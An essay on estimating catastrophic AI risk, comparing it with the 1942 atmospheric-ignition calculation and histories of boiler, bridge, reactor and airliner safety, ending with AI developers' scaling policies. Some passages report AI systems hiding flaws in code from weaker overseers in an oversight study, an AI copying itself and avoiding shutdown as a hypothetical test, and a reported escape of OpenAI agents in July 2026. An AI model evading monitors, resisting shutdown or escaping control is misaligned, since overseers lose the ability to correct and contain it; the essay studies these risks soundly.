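The physicists who built the atomic bomb faced a danger to themselves and everyone else, and they settled how large it was. In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group in Berkeley to work on the design. Edward Teller asked whether the heat of the explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing more heat that could spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the worry seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell Arthur Compton, who ran the research in Chicago. Hans Bethe soon found that the reaction was extremely unlikely to keep going.

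Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave the fullest calculation in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. For each temperature, they compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot gas would lose as radiation. If the losses are larger at every temperature, the reaction dies out. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen was much more reactive than they thought it was, and the losses were still larger. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell to a minimum of about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could heat a large enough volume of air to that temperature, and another kind of energy loss would have widened the margin. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and some of it had little experimental support.

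In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton about the decision. By her account, he said he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. Bethe later rejected the story and said there had never been any such chance. The 1946 report gives a safety factor but no probability, so it isn't clear where three in a million came from. It may have been Compton's own idea of a tolerable risk, or he or Buck may have misremembered.

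Physicists could settle the question because they already had a theory of how nuclei react and how hot gases lose energy. They could assume the worst about nitrogen's reactivity and still reach the same conclusion, so they didn't need its exact value. Nitrogen also behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it, and any competent physicist with access to the report could check the argument.

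Even so, a calculation of this kind can go wrong. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to explode with the force of about six million tons of TNT. The actual force was 15 million tons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. The fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The philosopher Toby Ord uses this case in his book *The Precipice* to argue that the atmospheric calculation was not reliable enough to stake humanity's future on.

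### A Compton constant for AI

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, told the *Guardian* in May 2025 that AI companies should calculate the risk of superintelligence, as physicists did for the atomic bomb, instead of saying that they feel good about it. He calls the probability that people lose control of an all-powerful AI the "Compton constant", and his own estimate was about 90 per cent. He thinks that if several companies arrived at similar figures, governments would find the will to agree on safety rules.

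Tegmark had just published a paper with three of his students, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, that tries to quantify part of the problem. They had AI models play games in which a weaker model tries to stop a stronger one from misbehaving. In one game, the stronger model hides a flaw in a piece of code and the weaker one looks for it. They rated the models' skill on the scale used for chess players, then worked out the best way to use a chain of weaker models to oversee stronger ones. When the supervised model was 400 points ahead, a gap at which the weaker chess player would score about 9 per cent, oversight succeeded about 52 per cent of the time in a debating game and between 9 and 14 per cent of the time in the other three.

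These are real measurements, and a developer could repeat them on its own models. But a 90 per cent chance of losing control also depends on several assumptions: that a superintelligence would try to escape, that it would be far more capable than whatever was overseeing it, and that this kind of oversight would be the only obstacle. Konopinski and his colleagues could make their least certain assumption as pessimistic as possible and still show that the air wouldn't burn. The estimate for AI can range from close to zero to close to 100 per cent, depending on how pessimistic the assumptions are.

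Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, are among the people who would have to calculate a Compton constant, and both have criticised putting a single number on the chance of doom, although neither says the chance is zero. A company that had to publish the constant would also have a motive to choose assumptions that made it small.

Publishing the figures could still help with the unilateralist's curse. If four laboratories estimated the risk at 15 per cent and a fifth at 1 per cent, the fifth would have to explain which assumption made the difference, and outsiders could examine it. For this purpose, the calculations behind an estimate are more useful than the estimate itself. Publication wouldn't settle how much risk to accept, which Compton seems to have decided for himself.

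### What to do when nobody knows

Uncertainty can be a good reason to hold back. A builder who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 30 per cent should act as if it were 15.5 per cent, rather than ignore the higher figure because the lower one might be right.

Waiting can be worthwhile even when the average risk looks acceptable, because a builder who waits can still build later, while building can't be undone. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing control is worth −9, and the risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 15 per cent. The average risk is 8 per cent, which is under the break-even threshold of 10 per cent, and building now is worth 0.20. But suppose a year of research would show which figure was right. The builder could then build if the risk was 1 per cent, for a value of 0.90, and stay out if it was 15 per cent, for a value of 0. The average is 0.45, more than twice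 the value of building now.

This argument holds only if the research produces an answer and the rival leaves enough time for it, and either condition may fail. If the experts would still disagree after a year, the builder will have given up that year without learning anything.

Doubt about the risk also makes it easier to keep building. A board can quote the superforecasters if it wants to build or Hubinger if it wants to stop, and nobody can show that either is wrong. A bridge company that ignored its engineers' figures would be negligent, but an AI company can find a respectable expert to support almost any figure it likes. The builders that gain most from going ahead are also the most likely to settle on a low estimate, and their estimates decide what happens. They also don't bear most of the danger. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study thought AI developers and governments were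 most responsible for preventing harm, but users and the general public were most exposed to it.

The insiders' figures don't fit this explanation well, however. Amodei's range starts at 10 per cent, and he continues to build. Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he takes part because he thinks AI would be developed even without him. Such people don't need a lower estimate to justify continuing, because everyone shares the hazard and they expect a rival to create it anyway. Agreement about the danger would therefore not be enough to stop a race, though it would make a truce possible between builders who could trust one another to keep it.

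### What might change people's minds

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 attempt to get 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, to agree. The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking to one another. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding didn't cause the disagreement.

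The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried group started from the fact that humans drove many less intelligent species to extinction. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which compares interviews with LeCun and Yampolskiy, traces the two men's dispute to similar differences over how the technology will develop and whether people can recover from its failures. LeCun expects gradual progress with time to fix each mistake, and the engineering view of AI safety depends on the same expectation.

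Progress in AI has changed people's forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive more than their estimates of its danger. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became famous, researchers moved their forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task from 2060 to 2047. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 per cent, where it had been since 2016, and the mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent.

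Progress has also been faster than forecasters expected. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers are now known. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the results AI achieved, and domain experts 24.6 per cent. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and domain experts 8.6 per cent. If experts are right that rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely, these surprises should raise their estimates of that risk.

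The people who predicted this progress best don't agree about the danger. Across all the questions, accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

The sceptics in the 2023 study said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, such as an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown, would sway them. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was at least a step towards such a demonstration. TMTPost reports that Coxon, who was already worried, called such incidents a warning that laboratories needed to coordinate. But a sceptic could see the same incident as a fault that people noticed, contained and repaired, as LeCun would predict.

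Accidents can even push risk estimates further apart when everybody reasons correctly. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.12 per cent and a worried expert puts it at 20 per cent, but they agree that a certain accident is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. By Bayes' rule, the accident should raise the sceptic's estimate to 0.36 per cent and the expert's to 43 per cent. The accident would have to be more than 90 times as likely in the dangerous world to raise the sceptic's estimate to 10 per cent.

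Governments may act on an accident long before experts agree on what it meant. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel put the chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030 at 50%. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models already on the market.

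## How boilers, bridges, reactors and airliners became reliable

The older technologies that people compare with AI failed often and in public. The danger of steam boilers was obvious by 1880, whereas experts can argue for years about an AI catastrophe because none has happened. We can therefore use the history of these older technologies to test the claim that builders want safety for its own sake. Most builders did want their machines to hold together, but how much they did about it depended largely on who got hurt and whether anyone could hold the builder responsible.

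### Boilers

A boiler keeps water liquid well above its normal boiling point. If the shell tears, the pressure drops and much of the water turns to steam at once, with enough force to wreck a building.

The deadliest American boiler explosion destroyed the steamboat *Sultana* on the Mississippi in April 1865 and killed more than 1,000 people, mostly Union soldiers going home from Confederate prison camps. The army paid steamboats for each man they carried. When one of the boilers sprang a leak at Vicksburg, the captain settled for a quick patch because he would have lost his passengers to other boats during a proper repair. He did so even though he was travelling on the boat himself, and he died in the disaster. Investigators never agreed on exactly why the boilers burst.

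Explosions on land killed fewer people at a time but happened constantly. *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, a March 1881 article in Scientific American, reports 170 explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555. Sawmills and other woodworking shops had 47 of the 170, more than any other kind of business. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, gives 159 explosions for the same year. An owner might lose a boiler and a shed, but American courts rarely made employers compensate injured workers. According to the trade magazine Design World, the rush to join the steam boom overshadowed the need for safer designs.

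The figures in *Scientific American* came from the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866. Hartford lost money whenever a boiler it insured blew up, so it had a financial reason to find corroded plates and jammed safety valves before they caused an explosion, and it could refuse to cover owners who wouldn't repair them. It also had plenty of data. If explosions are independent, a yearly count of 170 will usually vary by about 13, the square root of 170, through chance alone, so a precaution that prevented a quarter of explosions would stand out within a year or two.

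Owners could still go without insurance, and engineers were slow to adopt binding rules. Most of ASME's founders in 1880 were prominent machine builders who wanted somewhere to meet and a way to exchange technical information. The society didn't publish a code for building boilers until 1914. HSE Blog's *Boiler Safety* traces the code partly to a 1905 explosion at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, which killed 58 workers. Massachusetts passed boiler rules in 1907, and other states began to write different ones. Manufacturers then had a commercial reason to want a single code, because a boiler that was legal in one state might be illegal in another.

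The code replaced opinions about strength with arithmetic. A cylindrical boiler should burst at a pressure of about

P = S × t × E / R

where S is the strength of the steel, t is the thickness of the plate, R is the boiler's radius, and E is the strength of the riveted seams as a fraction of solid plate. Take a boiler five feet across, made of ⅜-inch plate, with steel that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch and seams 80 per cent as strong as the plate. It should burst at about 550 pounds per square inch. The code required a safety factor of five, so the owner could run it at no more than 110. Once a state had adopted the code, a manufacturer there could no longer undercut a rival by using thinner plate.

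Explosions became rare in the following decades, although boilers ran at much higher pressures. As steel and inspection improved, ASME cut the safety factor to four and then, in 1999, to 3.5.

### The bridge at Quebec

Boiler owners could save money by putting other people in danger. The Quebec Bridge collapsed even though its builders had much less to gain from taking risks.

According to *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907*, the bridge was the longest cantilever anyone had attempted, with a clear span of 1,800 feet over the St. Lawrence. On 29 August 1907 the half-built structure collapsed. Only 11 of the men on the span survived, and 75 workers died, 33 of them Mohawk ironworkers from Kahnawake.

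The fault was in the chords, the long steel members that carry much of a bridge's weight in compression. A long, thin plate buckles, or bows sideways, under a much smaller load than it takes to crush a short block of steel. Each chord at Quebec consisted of four plates side by side, joined by a lattice of small bars that was meant to make them behave as one thick column but was too weak to do so.

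Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, was among the most respected bridge designers in America. He had lengthened the span by 200 feet, making it longer than the spans of the Forth Bridge in Scotland, and approved higher stresses than engineers had used before. Nobody recalculated the weight of the longer bridge until much of the steel was ready. When the Canadian government proposed having someone else check the plans, Cooper objected, and the government backed down.

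Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge collapse* describes the bridge's last two weeks, when the bowing in one chord grew from 19 to 57 millimetres. Norman McLure, Cooper's inspector on the site, was convinced that the bowing had begun after the chord was installed. Cooper and the contractor at first thought the chord had been bent before installation, or that something had hit it. Cooper ordered a halt on 29 August, but the bridge fell that evening, before the men had stopped work.

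A royal commission blamed errors of judgement by Cooper and the contractor's chief designer, Peter Szlapka. STRUCTURE magazine's *Quebec Bridge* quotes the commission's finding that these errors did not come from ignorance, neglect of duty or "a desire to economize". This may be too kind, since the project had been short of money from the beginning. But Cooper had no rival trying to bridge the river first, and everyone involved wanted the bridge to stand. Stuart Russell is right that people don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, but the builders at Quebec might have done better to talk about it, because they were using a familiar method at an untried size, under a man whom nobody was allowed to check.

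The government then took over the project and replaced the single consultant with a board of engineers, which chose a far heavier design. Even so, the central span fell into the river in 1916 while crews were lifting it, killing 13 more people. The first train crossed the following year. Brady's *The Quebec Bridge collapse* also links the disaster to the formation of the American Institute of Steel Construction, which has written common design rules ever since.

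### Reactors without containment

A bridge or boiler mostly endangers people nearby, but a reactor can contaminate land hundreds of miles away. The last barrier against this is the containment building, a thick concrete shell, usually lined with steel, that encloses the reactor and its main cooling pipes. It has to withstand the pressure if a pipe bursts and the cooling water turns to steam. It doesn't increase the reactor's output, so an owner who thinks only about selling electricity has no use for it unless there is an accident.

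The United States built its first large reactors during the Second World War at Hanford, in Washington State, to make plutonium for the atomic bomb. *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* (Blandford and May, 2012) credits DuPont's chemical engineers with introducing defence in depth, the practice of putting several independent barriers between people and a hazard. But the government protected the public mainly by distance, moving people off a large area of dry land around the site. This was quicker than developing an airtight shell for a huge reactor that drew its cooling water from a river and returned it. Such shells, known as containment, became normal in America in the 1950s, when power companies wanted reactors near their customers.

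The Soviet RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, descended from plutonium reactors. Its fuel sat in more than 1,600 separate tubes running through a large block of graphite, and a tall machine above the core could change the fuel while the reactor ran. A shell around all of this would have been enormous and expensive, so the designers put strong compartments around part of the pipework and left the top of the reactor under an ordinary roof.

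Blandford and May count the missing containment as one of several faults. Under some conditions the RBMK's power rose when its water boiled, and also when operators inserted the control rods that should have shut it down. Incidents at Leningrad in 1975 and at Ignalina, in Lithuania, in 1983 had revealed these problems, but the Soviet authorities took little notice. In April 1986 the power surged during a test at Chernobyl and the reactor exploded. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes that year. The RBMK's builders had faced no commercial competition, so a lack of rivals is not enough to make builders careful.

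### Windscale

Britain wanted its own atomic bomb, and the United States had ended nuclear cooperation with its wartime allies in 1946, so Britain built two plutonium reactors, known as piles, at Windscale on the Irish Sea. Hampshire (2025), in *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1*, explains that a water-cooled reactor would have needed an empty zone around it in case the water stopped flowing, and Britain didn't have the land. The designers therefore cooled the piles with air, which passed through the graphite core and out of a chimney about 400 feet high. This avoided the danger of losing cooling water, but anything the air picked up in the core would go directly into the atmosphere.

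In 1947 Terence Price, a new recruit at the Harwell research laboratory, calculated what would happen if an atomic pile caught fire. The chairman of the design committee told him, "Don't be so silly lad," according to Nuclear Engineering International. The chairman thought nobody could filter the two tons of air that went up the chimney every second. John Cockcroft, the physicist who ran Harwell, took up the idea of filters after a visit to America. By then the chimneys were well advanced, so the builders had to put the filters at the top, and engineers called them Cockcroft's follies.

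After the American hydrogen bomb test of March 1954, Britain needed its own hydrogen bomb to win back American cooperation. In Daxue Sun's account, the pressure to produce one passed to the Windscale team. The bomb required tritium, which the piles now had to make although their designers had planned only for plutonium.

The graphite was also storing energy, because neutrons in a reactor knock carbon atoms out of place, as Eugene Wigner had predicted while working on the American wartime reactors. This energy can come out suddenly as heat, so operators warm the graphite from time to time to release it under control. The British had designed the piles before they knew about the problem, and had fitted too few instruments to monitor a release properly.

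On 7 October 1957, operators at Windscale began heating the graphite core of Pile No. 1 to release energy stored in it. The next day they heated the core again while parts of it were still getting hotter. An official inquiry under William Penney concluded that the second heating came too soon and was too fast, and that it probably burst a uranium cartridge, which then burned. The inquiry couldn't rule out that the fire started instead in a lithium-magnesium cartridge, used to make tritium.

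By 10 October the temperature was rising when it should have been falling, so the operators turned up the fans, which fed the fire. Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, left off his radiation badge so that nobody could send him home for exceeding the dose limit. He repeatedly climbed to the top of the pile that night to look down at the flames. Carbon dioxide didn't put them out. In the morning he ordered the fire crew to pump in water despite the risk of an explosion, then switched off the fans, and the fire went out.

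Radioactive iodine settled on the surrounding farms. The authorities banned the local milk, and the UK Atomic Energy Authority paid farmers £60,000 for the milk they poured away. Hampshire credits the filters with preventing a much worse disaster, while *Nuclear Engineering International* notes that they failed to stop two major releases. Both accounts can be true, because a filter that traps solid particles may let iodine vapour through.

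Penney's report was very critical of the Authority. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept it secret because he feared it would shake public confidence and affect a new nuclear agreement with Washington. The version he published put part of the blame on the operators. The fire led the government to create an independent inspectorate, and neither pile ran again.

The arms race was the reason for the haste, the tritium and some of the secrecy, but it doesn't explain why the operators' only formal written instructions for a tricky procedure were a memo of less than a hundred words.

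The US and Soviet navies were in the same arms race, and Blandford and May describe the US Navy's nuclear safety record as extraordinary. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran its reactor programme for three decades, controlled everything from research to the selection of officers, and went along on the first sea trials of new submarines. The Soviet Navy, hurrying to catch up, sent the submarine K-19 to sea with serious defects. Its reactor lost cooling in 1961, and eight of the men who went in to repair it died within weeks. Crews in both navies lived beside their reactors, so shared danger can't explain the difference, but Rickover's use of his authority to delay submarines can.

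### Hostages of each other

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and made it worse, and part of the core melted. The containment held and nobody was hurt, but the reactor, which had begun operating only the year before, was a total loss.

The same kind of valve had failed eleven times at other plants. The industry did not routinely share news of such failures, and many executives thought of a nuclear plant as just another power station. Within the year, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its first head, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had served under Rickover.

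Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known study of INPO, takes its title from the operators' position. Another bad accident anywhere might turn the public against every reactor in the country, so the best-run company's future depended on the worst-run one. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a serious accident at one plant could also cost every other operator up to $5 million for each reactor it owned. The blogger Devanney, a fierce critic of the government's regulators, writes that the law made the companies one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

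INPO keeps its plant ratings from the public, which makes it easier for inspectors to be blunt and for managers to admit mistakes. But insurers use the ratings to set premiums, and investors use them to judge utility shares, so a poor rating hurts managers even if there is no accident.

Running reactors well also turned out to be profitable. American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s, partly because well-run plants break down less. Blandford and May found that nuclear companies worldwide adopted better operating procedures more readily than flood defences. Better procedures made plants more efficient, whereas flood defences cost money immediately and might never be needed.

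INPO had less power over companies that ignored it. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's leaders a scathing letter, and the chairman and president soon left. The threat of a government shutdown made INPO's criticism much harder to ignore.

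Even together, the regulator and INPO, the industry's own oversight body, could miss serious problems. At Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2002, workers found that corrosion had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. In places, only three-eighths of an inch of stainless steel held in the high-pressure cooling water. Blandford and May call this a failure by the company, the regulator and INPO, and think the company probably put production first. Prosecutors later charged two former employees and a contractor with hiding evidence.

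INPO is the best example of an industry that policed itself because its members shared a danger, but its members had advantages that AI developers lack. Most American utilities in 1979 were local monopolies, so a company could teach its neighbour to run a reactor better without losing customers. The utilities also shared one government and one public. After Chernobyl, operators around the world formed a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, but it has no real authority and, unlike INPO, no influence over insurance premiums. Blandford and May describe its work as mainly sharing information.

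### Airliners

Fatal crashes have become far rarer per flight since the first jets, partly because competitors learned from one another's accidents.

De Havilland's Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air within three months, killing 56 people. British investigators put a whole fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out to simulate the pressure changes of repeated flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, it split near the corner of a window. De Havilland had tested a section of cabin more than 16,000 times without a failure. But it had first put that section under unusually high pressure, which inadvertently made the metal more resistant to cracking than the metal in the aircraft it sold. The British published their findings, and Boeing and Douglas used them. Boeing's 707 entered service in 1958 and soon outsold the Comet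 many times over.

Airlines found it harder to share mistakes that hadn't killed anyone. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an ambiguous clearance and nearly hit a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but about six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Since 1976 pilots from any American airline have been able to report errors in confidence to NASA, which passes on the lessons without the names.

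This system did not prevent the flawed design of the Boeing 737 MAX. In 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, which used less fuel than Boeing's 737. The next year American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, decided to buy it. Boeing responded by putting larger engines on the 737, a design that regulators had approved in 1967, instead of taking several more years to develop a new aircraft. The engines tended to push the nose up in certain manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push it down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

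The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes how a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air jet in Indonesia in October 2018. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew which switches to use. The captain left this out of the maintenance log. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. In March 2019 another bad sensor set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines jet, which crashed and killed 157 people.

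The committee named production pressure as one of five main causes. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports the finding that competition with the A320neo led Boeing to cut costs, and The Hill's *House report rips Boeing, FAA over mistakes before 737 Max crashes* also links the failures to Boeing's desire to keep up with Airbus. Competition also affected training, because airlines save a good deal of money if their pilots can switch to a new model without simulator training. Boeing agreed to give Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount on each MAX if regulators required simulator training, which gave Boeing a strong reason to keep MCAS out of pilots' manuals.

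Boeing's staff assumed that a pilot would recognise an MCAS fault and react within about four seconds, and they don't seem to have thought they were trading lives for sales. But in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have stopped the MAX during certification or after the Lion Air crash. It had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and the committee accuses it of having been captured by Boeing. Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the rules. After the crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more such crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX first,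 and the United States followed two days later.

The MAX was grounded in America for 20 months and cost Boeing at least $20 billion, far more than a second sensor or better training would have. Markets and regulators punished the company, as the commercial view of safety predicts, but too late to change Boeing's design decisions. At best, the system limited the number of crashes to two instead of 15.

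### Helping an enemy to be safe

Governments have sometimes helped their enemies avoid accidents. In a public speech in December 1962, a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described permissive action links, a type of lock for nuclear weapons, in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. After the Cold War, the United States went much further and paid for safer storage and transport of Russian warheads.

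China asked the United States for help with locks for its nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, but the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about how American weapons work. After September 2001, the United States spent about $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, including on helicopters, night-vision equipment and training, but it didn't hand over the locks. The Pakistanis worried that an American device might contain a hidden off switch.

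The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares cases like these in "Keep Your Enemies Safer". He argues that goodwill between governments doesn't fully explain them, because some safety technology is much harder to share. McNaughton could share the basic idea of a lock in a speech, but to fit an advanced one, engineers from both countries would have to work together on the weapon itself, which they will do only if they have already learned to trust one another.

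Secrecy can keep safety knowledge even from allies. When the United States stopped sharing nuclear information with Britain in 1946, it protected its bomb secrets but also separated the designers of Windscale from the people with the most experience of graphite in large reactors. Nobody can say whether closer contact would have prevented the fire, but it would have given the British a better chance of learning about Wigner's stored energy before they settled the design.

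### When there is no second accident

ASME could set a safety factor of five, and later lower it, because engineers had seen many boilers burst and many more hold. The Comet's makers needed two crashes and a wrecked fuselage to understand their mistake. Learning from failures this way won't work for a disaster that nobody survives, or even for one that happens every few decades. There were three major accidents at nuclear power plants between 1979 and 2011, far too few to show whether a new rule had cut the risk by a quarter.

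Insurance also works less well as the possible loss grows. Insurers generally limit what they will pay after a nuclear accident, and investors and taxpayers bear the rest. An insurer therefore has no more reason to inspect a plant that might cause $100 billion of damage than one that might cause only enough to reach the limit.

But people can also learn before a disaster happens. Blandford and May write that most knowledge of nuclear safety has come from research and everyday experience. All three of the big accidents also had smaller forerunners. In December 1999 a storm flooded the Le Blayais nuclear plant in France and knocked out some of its safety equipment. Its owner had planned to raise the sea wall but put off the work. France then improved its flood defences at a cost of about €110 million. The owner of the Fukushima plant in Japan had warnings about protecting its backup power but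 didn't act on them before the 2011 tsunami. Blandford and May suggest that about a billion dollars of precautions could have prevented some of the worst effects of the accident, which cost between $30 billion and $100 billion.

Fukushima's owner could have seen the danger before the disaster. If a site has a one in 1,000 chance of an extreme flood each year, its chance over a reactor's 60-year life is about 6 per cent. With ten such sites on different coasts, the chance that at least one floods in that time is about 45 per cent.

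People can learn about a disaster from a near miss only if the two have the same causes. Valves had already stuck in earlier incidents before the same fault destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island, so sharing reports of those incidents could have helped.

Barriers are useful even against an accident nobody has seen, if someone can work out what they must hold back. The containment at Three Mile Island worked the first time it had to deal with a melted core. The authority to stop work is also useful without past disasters to learn from. At Quebec, the growing bend in the chord was reason enough to clear the bridge, but nobody on site was able to give the order.

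An organization like INPO is harder to create before an accident. Its members believed that another accident could put them out of business, but only after the Three Mile Island reactor had partly melted without killing anyone. Builders whose first disaster would be final would have to be frightened into acting by an argument alone. In 1947 Terence Price had only a calculation to support his warning about Windscale, and the filters were installed because Cockcroft had the rank to insist on them.

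## What AI developers have done when safety cost them speed

AI developers have sometimes held a model back without waiting for anyone else to agree. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude a year earlier and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By then OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had started an AI boom. Anthropic released Claude that month, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. OpenAI also took time to test GPT-4 before releasing it that March. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had had six months with GPT-4 but were getting only days with OpenAI's newer models. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient.

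In these cases, companies were cautious while they had a lead and became less so once competitors were close. The leading developers have since written down what they will do before releasing a dangerous model, which should make their caution depend less on how close their competitors are.

### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three rely on conditional promises. Anthropic's original policy required the company to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model gained a dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If the company couldn't add them in time, it promised to stop training more powerful models.

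These promises resemble engineering standards because each developer's obligations depend on its own model's capabilities. But all three companies left themselves room to respond to competitors.

Anthropic's 2023 policy let it loosen its safety rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards a catastrophe. The October 2024 version also covered ordinary rivals. If another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without proper safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because the extra risk it added would be small. It would then have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

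When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause.

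Google DeepMind was vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it wrote that its measures would protect society only if other developers took similar ones, and that its own adoption might depend on theirs.

The companies' reasoning is sound for some dangers and weak for others. If a rival's model will help anyone design a pathogen, a terrorist can use that model, so OpenAI's refusal to help protects very few people. Loss of control is different because each system that might escape adds its own risk. Suppose a rival's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by itself. A second, independent system with the same risk raises the total to 19 per cent. If the second developer keeps its own risk down to 1 per cent, the total is only about 11 per cent. Its safeguards still prevent most of the harm its system could do, however careless the rival has been. A clause that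 treated misuse and loss of control separately would give a developer much less excuse to relax its safeguards.

### Anthropic's change of policy

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to separate what it plans to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it will "strive to advance" the industry-wide measures but doesn't promise to follow them if other developers don't. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, points out that the old policy had committed Anthropic itself to some of these measures.

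Anthropic (2026) said it had been hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it could hardly persuade them while it was unsure whether its own models had crossed one. It also complained that governments had turned their attention to competitiveness.

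The company added that a developer acting alone might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. RAND had described a level of security that could keep the most capable spy agencies from stealing a model. It had concluded that nobody could yet achieve that level, and that anyone who tried would probably need the government's help.

An engineer who can't meet a safety requirement can choose not to build, and in 2023 Anthropic unconditionally promised not to build in that case. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, explains why the company dropped that promise before any rival had forced it to. If one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic writes that this situation "has not yet arisen"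 but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's own plans differ most clearly from its recommendations for the industry when it comes to AI that can do AI research. Anthropic counts a model as reaching this level if it could replace all of the company's research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI had roughly doubled the speed of progress. At that point, Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble, test Claude's alignment systematically, and pay for ambitious security research. Its far more demanding recommendation for the industry is that each developer make a strong argument that neither a hostile state nor the company's own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself.

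Anthropic also promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. A player in a stag hunt would make the same promise, because in that game cooperating is the best choice only if the others cooperate too.

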